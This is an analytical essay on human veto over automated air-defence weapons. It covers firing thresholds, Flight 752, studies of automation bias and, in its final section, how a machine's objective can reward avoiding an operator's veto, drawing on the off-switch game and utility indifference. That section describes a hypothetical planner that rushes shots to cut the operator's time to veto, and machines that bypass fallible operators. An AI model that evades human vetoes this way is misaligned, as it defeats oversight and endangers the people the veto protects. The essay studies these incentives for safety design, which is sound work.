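Let p be the chance that the target is hostile, L the loss if a real attack gets through and W the loss from a wrongful shot. (W stood for the veto window in an earlier formula, but here it is a loss.) Firing does harm only if the target is friendly, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Holding does harm only if the target is hostile, so its expected loss is p × L. Firing on silence is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

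p > W / (W + L)

Suppose that a track is either a missile threatening 300 sailors or a friendly jet with two crew. Counting only lives, firing is better than holding if the probability that the track is a missile exceeds 2 / 302, or about 0.7%. If the track is instead either an attacker threatening 30 sailors or an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290 / 320, or about 91%. At even odds in this second case, firing would lead to 145 deaths on average and holding would lead to 15.

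The rule also helps explain why the Army was willing to leave Patriot in automatic mode. Bertuccelli estimated that shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people, while missing a missile could kill thousands. With ten deaths against 1,000, the rule favors firing when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1%. Even if only 18% of alarms were real, as in the earlier illustration, firing at a possible two-seat jet would save lives on average whenever a missile would kill more than about nine people.

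### What the rule leaves out

An L of 300 sailors is too high, because a missile that hits a ship rarely kills everyone aboard. The attack on the Stark killed 37. Setting L to 37 raises the threshold for the two-seat jet from 0.7% to about 5%. If the interceptor also stops only half the missiles it is fired at, firing saves half as many lives and the threshold rises to about 10%.

At a threshold of 1%, counting only lives would also justify a ship shooting down 99 friendly jets for every missile it stopped. No air force would fly near such a ship. The loss from a wrongful shot therefore has to include the aircraft, the missions pilots would refuse and the damage to an alliance.

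Errors in p matter when they move it across the threshold. Suppose a crew is 95% sure a track is hostile, but only 70% of such tracks are. If the alternative is the airliner, firing is the better choice at 95%, but at the true figure it would lead to 87 deaths on average, against 21 for holding. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of error, since the reports of a descent made an attack look more likely than it was.

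People also disagree about whether all deaths should count equally. Someone who thinks a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as failing to prevent a death would raise the jet's threshold from 0.7% to about 6%, and the airliner's from 91% to 99%. A captain who gave the ship's sailors three times the weight of strangers would lower the airliner's threshold from 91% to 76%. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, but a designer has to state them in order to use it.

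An enemy can exploit either default. If silence means hold, the enemy can protect itself by jamming the link or flooding the operator with tracks. A loitering munition that needs late approval is vulnerable to this. If silence means fire, the same flood can make a ship shoot at nearby friendly aircraft.

### When silence means that nobody looked

The p in the formula should be the probability that the target is hostile *given that the operator said nothing*. How much the operator's silence changes that probability depends on whether the operator was paying attention.

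Suppose half of a system's proposed targets are hostile. An attentive operator vetoes 95% of the friendly ones and, by mistake, 5% of the hostile ones. Out of 200 proposals, the operator stays silent on 95 hostile targets and five friendly ones, so a target the operator doesn't veto is 95% likely to be hostile. That probability is high enough to justify firing even at the possible airliner.

If the operator is too busy to look at half the proposals, an average of 97.5 hostile targets and 52.5 friendly ones go unvetoed. The chance that an unvetoed target is hostile falls to 65%, and the system should hold. If the operator looks at none of the proposals, silence gives no information about whether a target is hostile, and the chance stays at 50%.

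Firing by default becomes harder to defend as the workload rises, because silence is more likely to mean that the operator hasn't looked at the track. Yet a high workload is also the usual reason for choosing this default. A system could partly solve this by asking the operator to confirm having seen each track, without having to judge it, but each confirmation uses up part of the time available for a veto.

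Operators can still fall behind when much of the work is automated. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) modelled how many drones one person can supervise. Even under management by exception, which should keep most tasks out of the operator's queue, delays from losing track of the situation cut the predicted number by 36%, from 11 drones to seven. Drones in the model wait until the operator can attend to them, but a weapon that fires on silence would fire if the operator responded too late.

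### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. The written rule required the operator to hold fire if he could not reach his command, but he was able to fire anyway.

About four hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counterattack. The unit was a Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. By Iran's account, the unit's direction system was misaligned by 105 degrees. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concluded that this would probably have made the airliner seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, rather than from the airport to the southeast.

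| Local time | Event, largely by Iran's account |
|---|---|
| 6:12 | The airliner takes off |
| 6:13:56 | The operator takes it for an incoming cruise missile |
| 6:14:19 | He reports the target to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 6:14:39 | Having had no answer, he fires |
| 6:15:09 | He fires a second missile |

OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran Military Shot Down Plane After Chain of Errors* quotes Iran's July 2020 report, which says that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no order "are not authorised to fire". Janes (2020) likewise describes a standing order not to fire without the centre's permission. Silence therefore meant hold, but only procedure enforced this. If the launcher had needed an electronic release from the centre, the lost message would have prevented the missiles from launching.

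Such a lock would also have disarmed the unit if a real attack had cut its communications. Attackers usually strike air defence batteries first, so the operator had a personal reason to fear that. Under a rule to hold, a person in that position has to accept the risk of being killed.

An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the timeline shows that the operator fired 43 seconds after spotting the aircraft and 20 seconds after the failed report. He had another 30 seconds before the second missile, though by then he had already decided that the target was hostile.

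An answer from the centre would probably have saved the airliner. Janes reports that the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes before the operator's call and might have noticed the unit's alignment error.

The threshold for firing also favoured holding. Near an international airport, a target that isn't a missile could well be an airliner. If a cruise missile would have killed 50 people, firing at an aircraft with 176 aboard would have been expected to save lives only if the chance that it was hostile was above 78%. Nine flights had already left the airport that day, and the expected American counterattack never came.

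Most of this account comes from Iran, which denied the shootdown for three days and had an interest in blaming one operator. Canada's investigators could not confirm that the operator ever made the call. They found nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, and no evidence that jamming had cut him off. Their assessment was consistent with an overloaded network or command post. They put much of the blame on his superiors, who had about six hours and several earlier departures to discover that the unit was pointing the wrong way.

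### Experiments on consent and exception

Experiments with simulated drones suggest that management by exception can get more done but lets more serious mistakes through. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people search for targets with one, two or four drones, which they controlled by hand, by consent and by exception. Half the participants had a decision aid that was always right and half had one that was right 95% of the time, but they didn't know which they had. Participants performed clearly better by consent than by either of the other methods.

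Another experiment had different results. Each operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit, with one of four levels of automated help. Operators did best on several measures under management by exception, but their drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A veto saves the operator from answering every routine proposal, so it should do well on any measure that rewards speed. Its errors are rarer but much worse, and averaging scores over the whole mission can hide them. The threshold rule weights those errors by their severity. If one friendly loss outweighs many missed targets, the veto may be the worse system even if operators scored higher with it.

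Operators can also consent to a bad action without noticing the problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents in which the automation's proposed actions conflicted with what the pilots or air traffic control wanted. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead. The preference for consent in *Automation management strategies* therefore doesn't show that pilots are good at spotting bad proposals.

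The experiments support the claim that requiring approval protects against an operator who doesn't answer, but much less against one who answers without noticing the problem. They don't settle what an air defence crew should use, because the groups were small, nobody was under attack, and pilots in a descending airliner have more time than a ship's crew facing a missile.

### Different defaults for different targets

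The two thresholds worked out above, 0.7% and 91%, are so far apart that one default can't suit both cases. If the operator is silent, a ship could fire at a track skimming the sea at three times the speed of sound, which no airliner can do, and hold fire on anything that flies like a civilian aircraft. Location matters too, because an unidentified aircraft far from any air route is less likely to be an airliner than one beside an airport.

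If the system chooses the default from a target's label, a wrong label can produce the wrong default. Patriot's computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so a rule to fire at such missiles when the operator is silent would also have killed its crew. It is safer to base the default on measurements that a friendly aircraft could not produce, such as extreme speed. This also fails if interference creates a false track, as Hawley thinks happened before a Patriot killed Nathan White.

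Defaults that depend on the area need a correctly aligned radar. Experts told the Government of Canada that some countries mark civilian air lanes by hand on the screens of older missile systems. With a 105-degree alignment error, flight 752 could have appeared well outside its lane. The error should not have affected the plane's apparent speed or climb, so a rule to hold fire on anything climbing steadily might have protected it, if the unit measured height accurately enough.

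A default can also change with time. A commander might allow firing on silence for ten minutes after another sensor confirms a launch, when an alarm is most likely to be real, and then have the system go back to holding. The crew would have to know which default is in force, and the officer whose order led to White's death apparently did not know.

### Who should hold the veto

Giving one operator the veto makes the decision fast (11 seconds in the earlier example) and makes it clear who is responsible. But the veto works only if that operator is looking at the right track.

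Letting any one of several people veto a shot adds no delay, because the first veto stops it. It also catches more mistakes. If three people work independently and each spots 60% of friendly targets, together they spot about 94%. But they also stop more shots that should go ahead. If each wrongly vetoes 5% of valid shots, together they veto about 14%.

Extra vetoes make most sense where a wrongful shot would be worse than letting an attack through. In the example with the airliner and the 30 sailors, going from one veto holder to three cuts the expected deaths from about 59 to 11. In the example with the two-seat jet and the 300 sailors, it raises them from about 8 to 21. These figures assume that the track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly and that a vetoed attack always gets through.

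Three people who rely on the same faulty display are not independent checks, so giving all three a veto may add almost nothing. Each may also leave the decision to the others, which could help explain why the strike group was slow to stop the Gettysburg. One remedy is to make a named person accountable for every shot while leaving everyone else free to stop it.

Requiring two people to agree on a veto is slower and harder to justify than letting one person veto. The two need time to confer, the veto has to wait for the slower of them, and one person who has seen a friendly symbol can't stop the shot alone. If two people must instead agree to *fire*, either can stop the shot by refusing.

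A higher command may know things that the crew does not, such as which airliners have just taken off, but asking it takes time. If the operator in the example needed five more seconds to describe the track, the commander took seven to judge it and the reply took one to arrive, the total would be 24 seconds. That fits into the 53-second window for the slower missile in the worked example, but not into the 9 to 15 seconds that the captain of the Mason described. A commander who watches the same picture and can send the stop command directly avoids most of the delay, but needs a working data link and enough attention to follow every ship or battery under their command.

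When the time to decide is shortest, higher command can contribute more by setting the default in advance and sharing what it knows about friendly traffic before a track appears. If it keeps the final say, the procedure should cover what happens when either the operator or the command doesn't respond. Iran's rule required the operator to hold fire if the command didn't respond, but nothing in the launcher prevented him from firing.

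## Why do operators approve what the machine proposes?

Operators usually approve a machine's proposals because most of the proposals are right, and checking each one takes time and attention. In several experiments, people with an automated aid did better overall than people without one, but worse in the few cases where the aid was wrong, which are the cases that call for a veto.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

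Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine missed).

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment from the late 1990s that much later work builds on. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced when something needed a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

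The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

This is strong evidence of a bias because a perfect check was on the same screen. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Asking a crew how far it trusts a system may therefore reveal little about whether the crew will check it. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it, averaging 88.67 against 83.68.

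People can follow wrong advice without looking at the other evidence, after looking at it and discounting it, or after looking at it without taking it in.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a task closer to weapon control. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. Sixty-four students used a printed table to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target, once with the computer's ranked suggestions marked on the table and once without. The suggestions made them faster but not significantly more accurate.

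For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it could not take some of the intelligence into account. These students chose the wrong missile significantly more often than those with a correct recommendation but took no longer to decide, so many of them apparently did not stop to resolve the conflict between the intelligence and the recommendation. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, so the wrong recommendation may not have caused every mistake.

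### Quiet watches and lost context

People also become less attentive when a machine works well for a long time. In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, about testing the company's Autopilot driving system. Although the car was working properly, McNeill became so comfortable that he stopped watching the road closely and drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

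Experiments rarely reproduce the long wait between real targets. The students in Skitka's experiment had an event to deal with every 40 seconds for a little over an hour, whereas a crew may watch for many hours before a real target appears. Error rates on a quiet night at sea could therefore be higher than those measured in the laboratory.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

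Adding a second operator may help less than it seems. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, though the second person also had arithmetic to do. Her report cites an older study in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. This supports the earlier worry that when several people have a veto, each may leave it to the others.

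An operator can be fully attentive and still not understand the situation well enough to object. An operator who identifies a target by hand learns its speed, its route and what else is nearby, but one who only supervises may see the conclusion without learning these details. Cummings and Guerlain mapped the steps in redirecting a missile to find where this would happen. They thought a computer could safely filter up to 128 missiles for fuel and warhead, because the controller would lose nothing needed later. They were more worried about letting it choose the best missile, since the controller might then skip the comparison that would expose a bad choice.

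There is less evidence for this loss of understanding than for the other problems, at least in medicine. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found few studies that raised it. One, based on qualitative research in intensive care, suggested that more automation may leave clinicians less able to detect a system's errors.

### How readily people give way

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

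Participants changed 23% of their answers. Random advice should contradict a person about half the time, so they may have changed their answers in nearly half of all disagreements. But the average participant had identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly during practice, which is little better than guessing. Half of the advice was right, so someone who was guessing lost nothing by accepting it. The rate of changed answers therefore measures reliance more than bias.

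Knowing a little about AI seemed to increase reliance on its advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier rounds, the predicted chance of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were much better at identifying the aircraft during practice, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The gap is harder to attribute to the cadets' training, because they were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did.

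People deferred to the machine much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in simulated drone strikes saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

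| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Uncertainty explains the participants' deference to the robot better than haste does, because they could think for as long as they liked. Those who changed their minds had been about 50% confident in their first answer, compared with about 66% for those who didn't. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants that it was guessing, and they never learned which answers were right, so deferring to it was less foolish than the results make it look. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task did not model real military targeting.

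Wrong suggestions from a machine can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A weapon crew could face a similar sequence if its system performs perfectly in drills and makes its first serious mistake in combat.

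### What time pressure adds

In most recent experiments, people rely on automation more under time pressure, but it is less clear that they accept more of its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on whether pairs of faces showed the same person, varying only the viewing time (2, 5 or 10 seconds). After answering, participants saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time. They changed 17.7% of their answers after two seconds of viewing and 14.8% after ten.

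Seeing a wrong answer from the system reduced participants' accuracy by 44% under the two-second limit and by 31% under the ten-second limit. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

In a medical study, time pressure made the errors caused by wrong AI advice larger but not more frequent. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment about 7% of the time with or without the limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

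In the closest military experiment, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked participants to match missiles to missions and increased the time pressure near the end. Under that pressure, participants used the automation more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people relied on automation less when time was short, so the effect probably depends on the task.

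Following the machine can be a sensible response to time pressure if the pressure makes the person's own judgment worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, a time limit cut the accuracy of trainee doctors on obstetrics and gynaecology questions from 73.2% to 49.6%, while the accuracy of AI models fell only from 76.9% to 67.5%. The doctors and the models worked separately, so the study didn't measure reliance, but it shows how a person who was almost as accurate as a machine can become a much weaker check on it under pressure.

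None of these results gives an error rate for a missile crew. No participants were under attack, and Hua's had limited time to look but could take as long as they wanted to answer. A pathologist can also move partway towards the AI's estimate, while a crew must either fire or not.

Two other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem for a veto. Participants in the aircraft, drone and face experiments committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a crew often sees the machine's label first. The participants also had to give a final answer, but an operator with only a veto doesn't have to give one.

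### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice, and when the target is a real missile, a wrongful veto can mean losing the ship. Hua's participants would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time, but they averaged 78.9% with its help. They gave about 2,100 wrong final answers in 10,062 trials. The system was wrong in 774 trials, so in at least 1,300 cases they gave a wrong answer after seeing the right one.

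The West Point study's seemingly similar finding, "algorithm aversion" in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public, is misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the person did not switch, which apparently includes people who had already given the right answer. About half of all trials had correct advice, so if the 44% counted only rejected advice, cadets would have rejected nearly all the correct advice, which is implausible.

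False alarms are one reason operators distrust the machine. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* notes earlier findings that false alarms harm people's use of warning systems more than missed detections do. A crew that has seen many friendly aircraft labelled as missiles may hesitate when a real missile appears.

Approval also depends on the kind of question the machine is answering. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often distrusted a robot's moral reasoning even when they agreed with its conclusion. An operator might accept a machine's identification of a vehicle as a tank but not its judgment that destroying the tank is worth the risk to people nearby.

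Making people more suspicious of the machine would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they might also hold on to more of their own wrong answers. Experience may reduce both errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and doctors on diagnosing ear infections. Those with at least 11 years of clinical work were better than students at resisting wrong suggestions and at giving up their own wrong answers.

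### When a human check improves the result

If a system is more accurate than its operator, and the operator knows nothing that the system doesn't, the operator should usually follow it. Suppose the two disagree about whether a target is hostile, so that exactly one is right. If the machine is right with probability m, the person with probability h, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that the machine is right = m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

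In Hua's experiment, the machine was right 92.3% of the time and people working alone were right 65.3% of the time, which gives the machine an 86% chance of being right in a disagreement. Even participants who said they were "definitely" sure were right only 73.9% of the time, so the machine would still have had an 81% chance of being right when it disagreed with them.

Imperfect aids can also be worth having. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. Given those effects, the feedback would raise accuracy on average if it were right more than about 26% of the time.

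This argument depends on all errors being equally bad and on the system's accuracy applying to the case at hand. Neither is safe to assume in air defence. As the Patriot calculation showed, even if a system rarely mislabels an aircraft, most of its alarms can be false when real missiles are rare.

For a veto, the important question is whether the wrongful shots it stops outweigh the necessary shots it blocks. Let p again be the share of proposed targets that are hostile, W the loss from a wrongful shot and L the loss if an attack gets through. If the operator vetoes a share c of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones, the veto helps when:

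(1 − p) × c × W > p × f × L

The table shows three invented cases with 1,000 proposals each. In all of them, the operator wrongly vetoes 5% of the right proposals.

| Wrong proposals | Share of them vetoed | Wrongful shots stopped | Necessary shots stopped | Veto helps if W / L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 48 | 24 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 | 49.8 | 21 |

The operator in the second case might be just as good at recognising friendly aircraft in general, but tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. If both treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility, both will misidentify friendly aircraft with broken IFF sets. In the third case, the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes, so an equally skilled operator blocks about 21 necessary shots for each wrongful one stopped. As systems improve, operators need to veto more selectively to be of any use.

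In the earlier example of an airliner with 290 people and a ship with 30 sailors at risk, W / L is about 10. A veto would therefore save lives in the first case but lead to more deaths in the other two.

A human check is most valuable when the operator has information the machine lacks, such as a radio call from a pilot or a list of aircraft due to land. It can also help when both have the same information but tend to make different mistakes. Hua and colleagues cite research in which statistically combining independent human and machine judgments gave better results than either alone. That benefit shrinks if the person sees the machine's answer before forming a view.

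Extra information helps only if the operator uses it, as the students with intelligence about missile targets showed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on people who overrode faulty automated scores, reports that overriding works better when people have experience making the decision without the system. A crew that has only supervised may lack that experience.

The information also has to arrive within the veto window. Headquarters had a wider view of the air traffic, but this could help the crew that shot down the Tornado only if someone passed it on in time.

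## How should the machine's objective treat a veto?

A weapon's objective should not let the machine score higher by giving its operator less chance to veto a shot. The most obvious objective, a reward for each hit, does this because a vetoed shot never hits anything. Researchers have proposed rewarding the machine for vetoed shots, keeping it uncertain about what people want, and training it in ways that ignore interruptions. Of these, only uncertainty also gives the machine an incentive to keep its operator informed, and it works only if the machine's goal is already to serve people.

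### Written rules and weapon-to-target assignment

For now, machines that learn to avoid vetoes are mostly a problem for future weapons. Public sources describe fielded systems as following written rules, such as the doctrine statements on an Aegis ship or the criteria by which Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile. Such rules can be badly wrong, but they don't adjust themselves so that the crew vetoes fewer shots.

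Deciding which weapon to use against which target comes closer to pursuing an objective. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. It is an old one: *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), which proposes a way for several agents to solve it with little communication, cites Alan Manne's original paper from 1958. In a basic version, a program minimises the damage it expects from targets that survive:

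expected damage = sum over all targets of (threat value × chance that every weapon sent at the target misses)

Suppose a ship has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting, and faces two tracks with threat values of 10 and 4. Firing both interceptors at the first track leaves an expected damage of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 4 = 4.9. Firing one at each leaves 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, so the program splits them. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) adds a second aim, using fewer weapons, and notes that the military typically needs a solution within a few seconds.

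Neither aim takes the operator into account. If the operator vetoes the shot at the second track because it is a friendly jet, the expected damage rises from 4.2 to 7, as though the crew had let a missile through. This does no harm while the program only matches weapons to targets, because it can't influence the veto. A program gains an incentive to avoid vetoes when it also controls when or how it notifies the operator, and its score depends on what happens after the operator responds.

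A system that learned from a reward could meet both conditions. Research is moving towards more flexible planners, and *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to drive the assignment. But weapons mostly don't use learned rewards yet.

### A planner paid by the hit

A hypothetical planner earns a reward of 10 for each hit and nothing otherwise. It can give the operator full notice of a shot, or rush the shot and give short notice. Rushing makes the shot less accurate but leaves the operator less time to veto it.

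| | Full notice | Short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed shots that the operator vetoes | 30% | 5% |
| Success rate of the other shots | 90% | 80% |
| Average score at 10 per hit | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Average score if a vetoed shot earns its expected value | 9 | 8 |

The planner averages 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 per proposal with full notice and 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 with short notice. It therefore gives short notice even though its shots miss more often, and it does so without being programmed to avoid the operator.

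The extra score comes from shots the operator would have stopped. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed targets are friendly and every veto is correct. With short notice, the operator vetoes only 5 of those 30, so 25 of every 100 proposals become shots at friendly aircraft. These shots contribute 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2 to the score of 7.6. Without them, short notice would score 5.6, which is less than full notice.

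Designers could therefore fix this example by awarding no points for hits on friendly aircraft, or by subtracting points for them. That is possible in a simulator, where they know which aircraft are friendly. In combat, the planner would have to rely on the label that the veto exists to check.

The planner's incentive to rush also depends on how often the operator vetoes its shots. If the operator vetoes fewer than about 16% of them, giving full notice scores higher, because vetoes then lower the planner's score less than rushing would. The incentive to rush is therefore strongest when the planner proposes many bad targets, which is also when a veto is most needed.

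### Paying for vetoed shots

Another fix is to give the planner, for each vetoed shot, the credit that shot would have earned on average. A shot with full notice is then worth 9 whether or not the operator stops it, and a shot with short notice is worth 8. The planner gives full notice because it no longer loses anything from a veto.

This removes the planner's incentive to avoid the operator without adding one to inform them. The planner gives full notice only because those shots are more accurate, and in air defence waiting often makes a shot worse. If waiting cut the success rate of those shots from 90% to 79%, full notice would score 7.9 against 8 for short notice, and the planner would go back to short notice, however many friendly aircraft the operator could have saved.

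The credit also has to be about the right size. In this example, any credit above 5.2 makes full notice the planner's best option. But if the credit were 12, the planner would score higher for a veto than for a shot. It would average 9.9 with 30% of its shots vetoed, and 11.4 if it proposed such poor targets that the operator vetoed 80%. The planner would then propose shots in order to have them vetoed, and the crew would spend its time vetoing them.

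Even the exact credit can distort the choice of target. If the planner has a 90% chance of hitting a friendly aircraft that flies straight and a 60% chance of hitting a real missile, it earns 9 for proposing the aircraft, even if the operator is certain to veto it, and only 6 for proposing the missile.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would accept a veto without any special payment. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is:

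Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the values the robot thinks U might have, and π(U) is the chance the human allows an action worth U. The first part of the formula is the value of waiting, and the second is the best the robot can do without asking.

Suppose a shot is worth 10 if the target is hostile and −20 if it is friendly, and the machine is 70% sure the target is hostile. Firing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. An operator who never errs allows only shots at hostile targets, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ, the gain from waiting, is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The veto is valuable to the machine as information. Waiting is also worth more when the operator is better informed, so this machine's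 objective, unlike that of the planner with credits, rewards giving useful notice.

The result weakens when the operator makes mistakes. The table adds an operator who vetoes 5% of good shots and allows 20% of bad ones.

| Machine's confidence that the target is hostile | Fire at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Wait for the fallible operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.45 |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 9.37 |

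At 70% confidence, the machine should still wait for the fallible operator. At 99%, it does better by bypassing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², their formula becomes:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

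Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if it is uncertain enough and the human's answers track the action's value closely enough.

The danger for a weapon is overconfidence. If the machine assigns a 99% probability that a target is hostile, but only 70% of such targets are, it bypasses a veto that would have been worth 4.45 per shot. A designer could make the machine less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that this loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

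The game does not model time, but the formula can treat a late answer as another kind of mistake. Suppose the operator is perfect but answers too late in a share q of cases. If silence means fire, Δ at 70% confidence is 6 × (1 − q), which falls towards zero but never becomes negative. If silence means hold, Δ is 6 − 7q, and the machine does better alone once the operator is late more than 86% of the time. At 99% confidence, that limit falls to 2%. Holding fire protects people when the operator is absent, but it also gives a confident machine more reason to bypass the operator.

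Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the main results of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* depend on the assumption that waiting carries no penalty. But a missile keeps approaching while the operator thinks. In the example, the 99% confident machine would bypass even a perfect operator if the delay carried a penalty of more than 0.2.

Garber and colleagues mainly studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one, while mismatched code scores -5 on the old system and -1 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the human says yes only on the new system, for an average score of 1. If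 the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant that shares the human's goals therefore sometimes does better by not asking.

If the assistant could tell the human the code type, the human could refuse only the mismatches, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always ask. The same applies when a weapon has more sensor data than its operator, and the operator may know which friendly aircraft are due back. Showing the operator everything would remove the reason to bypass them, but they may not have time to read it. Showing a little more does not always help, because Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information can make the best strategy less deferential.

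All these results assume that the machine's objective is already to benefit the human. The planner rewarded for each hit doesn't meet this assumption, and wouldn't even if it were less certain about its chance of a hit. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving a machine such an objective a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown.

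### Utility indifference

Indifference methods don't require the machine to share people's goals. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator. If the AI valued an explosion exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong's formula adjusts the value of each outcome with an explosion:

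new value = old value − average value with an explosion + average value without one

Both averages cover outcomes that share a history up to that point, so the AI's expected value is the same either way. The credit for vetoed shots is based on the same idea.

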